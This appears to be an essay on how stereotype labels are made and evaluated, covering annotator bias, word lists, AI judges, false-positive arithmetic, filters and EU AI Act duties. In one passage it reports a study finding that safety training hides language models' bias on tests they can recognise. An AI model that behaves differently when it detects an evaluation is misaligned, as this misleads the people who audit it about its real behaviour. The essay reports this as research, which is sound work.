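Stereotype labels involve questions of both fact and judgement. Whether a sentence calls a group lazy is close to a matter of fact, while whether a joke about the group is cold is more a matter of judgement. Low agreement doesn't show which kind a question is. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, like Krippendorff's alpha) of only .25 for doctors grading ovarian cancer slides, but few patients would accept that every grade was equally valid.

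Poorly defined categories can also cause disagreement. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose checking for this before settling on labels. They break each category into yes-or-no questions, then look for questions that split the annotators and for categories that often apply to the same text. They tested this on sentences from commercial documents, which experts wanted to sort by the kind of benefit each claimed. A few questions caused most of the disagreement, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one.

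A researcher studying warmth could similarly ask whether a sentence calls the group dishonest, unfriendly or threatening. If people agree on those answers but not on "cold", the problem is probably the definition of warmth, much as "assertive" caused confusion in the ratings of farmers.

Keeping minority opinions in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets to predict individual people's ratings of texts. The algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with the other annotators. Each extra standard deviation of disagreement raised the average squared error by .025 of the squared width of the rating scale, with a 95% interval from .016 to .033. On a scale from −3 to 3, this is an increase of 0.9 (.025 × 6²).

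The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference. Collecting more ratings from dissenters may therefore not be enough to make a model represent them, although the study did not test this by adding or removing data. Some dissenters may also have been careless annotators, who disagree with everybody and are hard for any model to predict.

### Annotators have stereotypes too

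A rater's own prejudices can affect the label. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 US adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate eight groups on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. They averaged the first three traits into a warmth score and used intelligence as the measure of competence. The same people then decided whether each of 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab was hate speech. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of the posts.

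Participants applied the hate speech label more often when they thought the targeted group was competent. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with about 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more at the highest score than at the lowest. Warmth had no significant effect. Participants also disagreed with each other less about posts on groups they considered competent. Each extra point was associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreement (coefficient −0.29, e^(−0.29) = .75).

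The researchers suggest that people tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent. If so, untrained raters give the least protection to the groups with the worst image. But the effect on the number of labels is small, and the researchers deliberately chose disputed posts, which may have given personal opinion more influence than usual.

Training annotators changes the pattern but does not remove it. In a second study, the researchers analysed labels from 18 trained research assistants for 27,665 Gab posts. These annotators also agreed more about posts mentioning groups seen as competent, but they labelled fewer of those posts as hate speech. This may be because they had learned to look for attacks on the usual targets. The posts may also have differed, since people on Gab probably write less hate about these groups.

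This second study inferred how each group is stereotyped from word embeddings and fixed lists of 184 warmth words and 192 competence words, rather than asking the assistants about their own stereotypes. Part of the evidence against human raters therefore depends on word lists. The researchers then trained a classifier on the assistants' labels, and it made more errors about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent, both by flagging harmless posts and by missing hateful ones.

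### Is it wrong to label text without asking anyone?

A word-score list lets a researcher decide how a text portrays Muslims or poor people without any of them having a say. This seems unfair because they are the ones who suffer if the label is wrong, since a system that passes a faulty test may produce text that insults them.

Hiring crowd workers often fails to solve this problem, because a small random panel will usually include nobody from a small minority. The UK panel for *StereoTales* was mostly white. Recruiting raters from the group described gives them a say, but it also makes them read the worst of what people write about them. The 18 assistants who labelled the Gab posts read an average of 5,109 each. The study did not measure how this affected them, but that is a lot of abuse for anyone to read, especially someone whose own religion or race is the target.

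Researchers can consult people without giving them thousands of abusive posts. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* used a survey in which people could share a stereotype they had heard or that had affected them in daily life, with optional questions about their background. Members of a group can also help define the categories, check a sample of the labels or contribute to community-built resources.

Another complaint is that nobody is accountable for the label. If a program labels a community "cold and incompetent", the user can blame the word list, and its makers can say they warned against using it unchecked. Defenders can reply that a published list has named authors and entries that anyone can inspect, so a critic can discover that "setup" counts as immoral. Crowd workers are usually anonymous, so nobody can ask the five raters why they chose 0.

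Responsibility should therefore rest with whoever chooses the list or the voting rule. Basile and colleagues similarly treat merging answers as a matter of responsibility as well as data quality. An evaluator who publishes a label should be able to explain where it came from, whom they consulted and what they would do if members of the group objected.

The third concern is that a low bias score may lead people to trust a model that stereotypes in ways the test doesn't detect. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, show how easily this can happen. The researchers, who work for the company Enkrypt AI, gave seven language models about 45,000 prompts covering seven tasks. They took the stereotype labels from published social science instead of asking raters about each item.

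Among the prompts it answered, GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotypical choice 100% of the time when deciding which of two groups should get a job or resource, but 57% of the time when completing sentences. A score of 50% means no preference, so someone who ran only the sentence test would have found the model nearly neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16% when judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, which looks like a strong tendency to avoid stereotypes.

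Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training hides bias on tests that a model can recognise. The refusal rates support this better than the scores do. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decision prompts and under 2% of the sentence prompts, but it gave its most stereotypical answers on the more obvious test.

Human labels would not have prevented the problem, since a model can do well on a crowd-labelled test and badly on another task. False reassurance is mainly a reason to use several tests. But word lists add their own risk, because their dimensions leave out some beliefs.

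The most troubling objection is that a list can present old prejudice as fact. To score one item, the Enkrypt AI test must record "Brahmin", the name of a high caste, as the stereotypical answer for a person "considered pure and sacred". The researchers include this to catch models that repeat the belief. Someone who finds the answer key without that explanation could mistake this entry for a statement of fact about Brahmins, or for the correct answer.

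Asking people doesn't remove this danger, because a majority can share a prejudice. If most raters think a group is incompetent, their average becomes the "correct" label, with the added authority of a survey. With an old list, readers can at least see from the date that its contents may be outdated. The best protection is to say whose belief a label records, as in "US adults in 2025 thought that society saw this group as cold", because "cold" alone in a spreadsheet column looks like a claim about the group.

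None of these arguments shows that it is always wrong to label text without asking anyone. If the aim is to measure a broad trend across millions of posts, using a word list may do less harm than making people read them. But it is wrong to present a label as a community's view when nobody consulted that community, whether the label came from a word list or a majority vote.

### AI models as judges

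Researchers increasingly use AI models to judge stereotypes. A model can read the whole sentence, costs much less than crowd workers and spares people from reading abuse. How well it agrees with people depends heavily on the task. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested one AI judge on stereotypes about groups in India, and *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two on gender bias in stories about relationships. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) covers the related task of rating replies to hateful posts. The table also includes the ratings of harm that Le Jeune and colleagues collected from 23 models.

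| Study | What the AI judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *FairI Tales* | Whether a response linked a group to a stereotype specified in advance | Over 90% |
| *From Individuals to Interactions* | Status, stereotypes and the main character in 100 stories | 69% to 86%, against a majority vote |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | How harmful 1,580 associations were | Rank correlation of .62 |
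| *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* | Relevance of single replies to hate against LGBTQ+ people | Kappa of .06 |

The high figures mostly come from tasks where the judge checks a text against a definite answer. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), two AI judges agreed closely with trained annotators about stereotypes in image descriptions. The judges compared texts without seeing the image, and the researchers had expected high agreement on such a narrow task.

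*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found that models' desirability ratings for single trait words closely tracked averages from large human samples. A model could therefore probably produce a passable list of word scores, but the list would handle context as poorly as any other.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* compared how people and models ranked whole groups on competence and warmth. The rankings correlated strongly for competence and moderately for warmth, and the models rated the groups more positively overall than people did.

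The choice of measure can make the same judge look good or bad. Suppose a person and an AI judge each check 100 replies for safety. Each flags two as unsafe, but they flag different ones, so they agree on 96. Because both call 98% of the replies safe, they would agree on .98² + .02² = 96.08% by chance, and

kappa = (.9600 − .9608) / (1 − .9608) = −.02

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), which used AI judges to rate replies to hate speech, reports negative values of alpha for the same reason. Exact agreement on whether replies were correct still ranged from 62% to 97%. The researchers conclude that the negative values don't indicate poor agreement. But in the invented example, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 98 replies and miss the two that the person considered unsafe. An agreement rate above 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common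 each answer was.

Researchers can also raise the figure by removing difficult cases. To choose a judge of warmth and competence, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) had two trained annotators label 300 samples and kept only the samples they agreed on. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched these labels best. This is a reasonable way to rank candidates, but it doesn't show how a judge handles disputed texts. If a fifth of all texts are disputed, and a judge is right on 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the disputed ones, its overall accuracy is 82% (.8 × 90% + .2 × 50%).

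Scoring a judge against the majority vote of the nine raters also favours the majority's view on a disputed text. A judge that answers −3, like the four raters who belong to the minority, counts as wrong. Choosing the judge with the highest score then means choosing the one that agrees most often with the raters outside the minority.

The ethical objections to word lists also apply to AI judges, which give the people described no more say and may give their concerns too little weight. The models that Le Jeune and colleagues tested rated associations involving age, religion, education, income and immigration status as less harmful than the UK panel did. They rated associations involving gender, which fairness research has studied far more, as more harmful. The differences were small, from about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but models from different companies showed the same pattern.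 The models' ratings also varied less than people's did, so a panel of several models is a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

False reassurance is a particular risk when a model checks its own work. Education and income were among the attributes involved in the most harmful associations in the models' stories, and among those whose harm the models underrated most. A developer who had a model screen its own stories would probably miss problems where they were most common. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models they were testing, to classify answers on three of their tasks.

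Responsibility is also harder to trace with an AI judge. It has no entries for a critic to look up, as a word list does, and a company may change or withdraw the model. A research team can reduce this problem by using an open model, keeping the exact version, and publishing the model's instructions and all its answers.

AI judges, like translated word lists, are tempting for languages with few annotators. Orai's *Adimen artifizial sortzaileek euskaraz sortutako edukietan gizarte-alborapenen inpaktua gutxitzea helburu* (2026) announces a method that uses an AI judge to find stereotypes in Basque text generated by other models. Orai worked with a university group that studies migration to develop tasks suited to Basque society. Orai calls the measurements repeatable and reliable, but the announcement gives no figures for agreement with Basque speakers, which readers would need to judge reliability.

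*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of general statements about whole categories, warns against replacing human participants with models whose judgements haven't been checked. Each target group should be checked separately. In the study of replies to hate speech, the judge's coherence rankings correlated with people's at .49 when the target was Black people, but at only .23 when it was immigrants. In ratings of suitability, agreement was lowest for replies defending women, where it was worse than chance.

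## When to keep a bias-evaluation model out of real use

A scoring tool can be good enough to compare thousands of texts and nearly useless for judging one. Suppose a program scores the warmth of posts about two groups. Posts about the first group average 0.1 points higher, and the scores of single posts scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 posts per group, the standard error of the difference is

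√(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.014

The gap of 0.1 is about seven times this figure, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a random post about the first group will score higher than a random post about the second only about 53% of the time.

### The rules published with Words of Warmth

The Words of Warmth paper ends with rules for using its word list. Above all, Mohammad says nobody should use the list on its own to detect stereotypes in individual utterances. Users should at least combine it with other information, large amounts of text and knowledge of the context.

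Ambiguous words are one reason for the rule. If cold words become much more common between two periods with thousands of words each, a few words used in an unusual sense will hardly affect the result, but one such word can decide the label of a single sentence. Mohammad also asks users in specialised fields to correct or remove entries whose main meaning is different in their field.

Other rules limit what users may conclude. A researcher may report that trust words appeared 20% more often around a group's name, but should not claim that trust in the group grew by 20%. Most of the raters lived in the United States, so conclusions apply mainly to English speakers there. The sample is skewed even for that country, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger than the population and are more often white and male.

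Mohammad also recommends comparing scores rather than interpreting them on their own. In 3.1 million posts from the United States and Canada, the average score was about 0.50 for warmth and about 0.14 for competence. People use many warm words in ordinary sentences, while one or two cold words are enough to make a sentence cold. Posts about a group with a warmth score of 0.30 would therefore seem warm compared with zero, although they would be colder than the average post.

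These rules are advice, and anyone who downloads a list can ignore them. Mohammad (2023) warns in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* that misusing similar lists can lead to conclusions that directly harm people.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of the messages a detector flags can be false positives even if it classifies most messages correctly. Suppose 2% of messages contain a stereotype, and a detector correctly classifies 85% of the messages that contain one and 85% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 10,000 messages.

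| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a stereotype | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Contains no stereotype | 1,470 | 8,330 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,640 | 8,360 | 10,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

(.02 × .85) / (.02 × .85 + .98 × .15) = .017 / .164 = 10.4%

Only about one flag in ten is correct, because harmless messages are so common that the 15% flagged by mistake far outnumber the real cases. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would need to be right 98% of the time on both kinds of message.

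The 2% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In the *GeniL* study, 5.9% of web sentences that contained both a group and an attribute generalised about the group. At that rate, about 26% of the flags would be correct, compared with 85% in a test set where half of the items are stereotypes. A detector can therefore look far better in a published test than on ordinary messages.

The same detector can still estimate how common stereotypes are. If *p* is their true share, the share of messages it flags is

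flagged = .85p + .15(1 − p)

which gives

p = (flagged − .15) / .70

The detector flags 16.4% of the messages, so *p* is (.164 − .15) / .70 = 2%, which is correct. An auditor can calculate *p* without knowing which flags are correct.

However, the estimate requires accurate error rates. If the detector wrongly flags 16% of harmless messages about one group instead of the assumed 15%, the formula gives 3.4% for that group, which overstates the stereotyping it faces by 70%.

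### Filters that remove the wrong text

A filter removes any text it flags by mistake. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word from a fixed list of terms considered obscene or offensive.

The filter removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with about 6% of those in White American English. These figures are approximate because a program guessed the dialects, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. The researchers read samples of the removed pages and found that 36% of those that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian"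 were neither offensive nor sexual.

That list targeted obscenity, but a filter based on warmth and competence could fail similarly. On Mohammad's list, "disabled" has a very low competence score, which reflects how raters thought English speakers perceive the word. A filter that removes text with low competence scores could therefore delete a post by someone who says they are disabled and looking for work.

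*GeniL* distinguishes between mentioning a stereotype and promoting it. A filter that ignores this distinction would also remove criticism of stereotypes, and members of the stereotyped groups probably write much of that criticism.

### Decisions about individuals

An employer might use a detector to find staff who write prejudiced messages. If it wrongly flags 15% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who writes ten harmless messages has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of being flagged at least once. People who write more, or whose work involves discussing social groups, would face more suspicion whatever their views.

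Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental program to rate job applicants from one to five stars based on the words in their CVs. Amazon developed it using ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

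Amazon's program shows how a word unrelated to ability can lower a person's score. It also shows that correcting individual words, the usual way to repair a word list, may not be enough. However, the program did not use stereotype labels, and it may not have kept anyone from getting a job.

### When developers train a model to lower its score

A bias score can lose its meaning once developers use it as a target. Gonen and Goldberg showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), a study of two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One method, from 2016, used linear projection to remove the direction from "he" to "she" from words that should be neutral, which reduced their bias along that direction to zero.

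Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards men and the 500 most biased towards women in the original embeddings. They used a program to sort the words into two clusters by similarity, without using the gender labels. The clusters matched the two sets with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words stereotypically linked with women, such as "receptionist".

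A developer could get a similar result by training a chatbot to use fewer words listed as cold or incompetent. The chatbot might stop calling an immigrant applicant "incapable" and instead write that he "may be happier in a role without customers". Its score based on the list would improve, but the advice would be just as damaging.

Anyone who trains a model to lower a bias score needs to evaluate it with a test built differently, and keep that test's labels out of training. A second word list with the same seed words would not be different enough.

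### The case for deployment

Leaving detectors unused also has a drawback, because people continue to receive stereotyped text and no panel can read everything a popular service produces. A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful for deciding what a person should read first. In the example of 10,000 messages, a moderator who read only the 1,640 flagged ones would skip 84% of the messages and still see 170 of the 200 stereotypes.

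In *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, Liu (2024) suggests that platforms prompt users to choose less stereotypical wording. This is milder than removing their text, because a writer can ignore a mistaken prompt and lose only a few seconds. But if nine in ten prompts were mistaken, writers would soon learn to ignore them all.

Liu's labels came from human judgments rather than a word list. Two annotators, including Liu, chose the most and least stereotypical sentences in each of 8,799 sets of four. A program turned these choices into scores from −1 to 1 for 2,976 sentences, which US crowd workers had written for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Three small language models were trained on the scores, and the best model's predictions had a correlation of .81 with the scores of held-out test sentences.

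The correlation measures how well the model learned the joint judgement of two annotators. Scores computed separately from each annotator's choices correlated at .90, even though the two disagreed on the least stereotypical sentence in about half of the sets and on the most stereotypical one in a fifth. They settled these disagreements by discussion. The table shows some of the resulting scores.

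| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "The mommy is nurturing to her children" | −0.25 |
| "Japanese people are workaholics about their jobs" | 0.10 |
| "My friend from Bangladesh is very poor" | 0.13 |
| "The policeman was racist" | 0.22 |
| "Most Muslims are violent" | 0.44 |

A platform that prompted users whenever a sentence scored above 0.15 would catch the sentence about Muslims. It would also prompt someone reporting a racist policeman, and it would miss the generalisation about Japanese people.

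The trained models also gave higher stereotype scores to negative film reviews than to positive ones. Liu takes this to mean that people rely on stereotypes more when they criticise. But the models may have learned only that negative wording often goes with high scores. If so, the prompts would mostly interrupt people who are complaining. Liu did not test the prompts on users, so it is unknown whether they would change what anyone writes.

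In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) describe a detector meant for auditing training data and model outputs. They want to reduce stereotypes in the training data because safeguards on finished models often fail when the wording of a prompt changes slightly.

Their method asks a language model questions about a sentence's form. In "Women can't drive in the rain", for example, a plural noun names the group, the claim covers all of its members, and it describes a lasting trait. A formula then combines the answers into a score, using weights learned from Liu's ratings. An auditor can see which features produced the score, an advantage over a model that returns only a number.

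GPT-4 answered questions about 100 CrowS-Pairs sentences on race or gender with an average accuracy of 83%, and the open model Llama-3.3-70B with 81%. The correct answers came from two annotators, who agreed almost perfectly even before discussing their differences. But all 100 sentences were stereotypes, so the test can't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm on harmless text. The 81% and 83% are also not rates of correct detection, so they don't belong in the base-rate calculation.

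The score also doesn't reflect what a sentence claims. A sentence saying that Black people seldom spend time in nature received the same score as one saying that they will steal anything, because the two have the same form. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't measure harm, and say it is not yet efficient enough for large amounts of training data. They also cite an earlier evaluation of stereotype recognition in which the best model, GPT-4, was only 65% accurate. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

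Auditing is the safer of the two proposals because an auditor can work with totals, check a sample by hand and correct for known errors before the results affect any writer.

### When to exclude a tool

The table gives conditions under which an organisation should keep a stereotype detector or word list out of real use.

| Condition | Reason for exclusion |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it on the language and population concerned | Its error rates are unknown, and most of the false alarms may fall on one group |
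| The labels have no date | Users can't tell whether beliefs or word meanings have changed since |
| The score would decide what happens to a person | Single scores are noisy, and most flags are wrong when stereotypes are rare |
| Nobody reviews the flags, or the people affected can't appeal | False alarms would go unnoticed and uncorrected |
| The use goes beyond the licence or the stated purpose | The makers have not permitted the use, or their tests don't cover it |

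Testing on the right population usually means collecting new data, since most fairness datasets are only in English, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. The amount needed is manageable. To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 15% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs

1.96² × .15 × .85 / .03² ≈ 544

harmless texts for each group. People from the population concerned should label them, and the tester also needs enough real stereotypes to find out how many the tool misses.

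Human review helps less than one might expect. If a reviewer who is also right 85% of the time checked the 1,640 flagged messages, they would confirm about 145 real stereotypes and 221 harmless messages, so only 40% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If a second reviewer of the same ability checked those, the share would rise to 79%, but only 123 of the original 200 stereotypes would remain.

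These figures depend on the detector and the reviewers making mistakes independently, but a reviewer who knows that a program flagged a message may be inclined to agree with the flag. Reviewers should therefore see the surrounding conversation and, where possible, some unflagged messages mixed in. In an appeal, the writer can add information that no reviewer has, such as that a remark was a quotation or a joke between friends.

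A flag should only be a reason to read the message, however many reviewers there are. If an employer disciplines someone, the evidence should be what the person wrote and its context, not the score.

Licences vary between lists. On the home page of Words of Warmth, Mohammad offers the list free for non-commercial research and education, while companies have to ask about a commercial licence. Users may not redistribute the list, and the National Research Council Canada, which owns it, gives no warranty that it is accurate or fit for any particular purpose. One use suggested on the page, tracking how warmly people write about a product, is commercial. A licence would permit that use, but it wouldn't make the list any more reliable for judging a single message.

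### What to record

Most of these conditions can be checked only if someone has recorded how the labels were made. The record below uses invented test results and describes an invented case, in which the operator of an Irish web forum uses Words of Warmth to track how members write about different groups.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| List and date | Words of Warmth, version 1, June 2025 |
| Whose judgement | English speakers, 69% of them in the United States, rating single words |
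| Scoring rule | Percentage of warm words minus percentage of cold words; cut-offs at −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Changes | 40 entries removed because they have another meaning in Ireland |
| Tested on | 3,000 forum posts from 2026, rated by 30 people in Ireland, including 10 Irish Travellers |
| Errors | Scores too low by 0.02 on average, but by 0.09 for posts about Travellers |
| Permitted use | Monthly comparisons between groups, after correcting for these errors |
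| Excluded use | Removing posts or warning members |
| Licence | Commercial licence from the National Research Council Canada |
| Responsible person | Named member of staff, who also handles complaints |
| Next check | June 2027, or earlier if the forum adds another language |

The record's line on errors keeps the operator from overstating how coldly members write about Travellers. The excluded uses need a separate line because a later employee may find the program without knowing why the operator chose it. For a detector that flags single messages, the record should also give the share of flags expected to be correct when stereotypes occur at a realistic rate.

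### What the EU AI Act asks

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, many duties depend on a system's intended purpose. Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, an online copy of part of the Act, includes the Act's definition of this purpose as the use the provider has in mind, with its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. A company that calls its detector a research aid in the manual but advertises it for hiring has therefore made hiring part of the detector's intended purpose.

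The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. High-risk areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. A detector that helped to rank job applicants would probably count as high-risk. Moderating ordinary social media posts is not a listed area, so a filter that wrongly removes posts could fall outside these rules.

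The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they label training, validation and test data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also suit the people and places the system is intended for. A provider using warmth labels would have to explain what "warmth" is supposed to measure, and could hardly justify testing a product for Poland only on American English.

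If a high-risk system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data. This could apply to a program that only looks words up, although such a program may be too simple to count as an AI system. Article 10 does not prescribe a specific bias test, so using a published word list does not by itself satisfy it.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced the paragraph of Article 10 on using sensitive personal data to detect bias with a broader rule in a new Article 4a. Providers and users of many AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, may now process sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete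 it afterwards.

This could help an organisation check whether its detector wrongly flags more posts by Muslims than by other people, which it can't do without knowing who wrote them. The new article permits such checks for systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them. The regulation cites tools that score applications for public permits as an example of systems whose bias can exclude groups from services.

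The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. According to White & Case, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system will need instructions that state its intended purpose, its limitations and its accuracy in testing, according to the text of Article 13 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An employer would learn little from a single accuracy figure such as 85% unless the instructions also stated how common stereotypes were in the test.

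The AI Act still exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The exemption covers a university that builds a detector to compare language models for a study, but not a company that later sells the same detector to employers.
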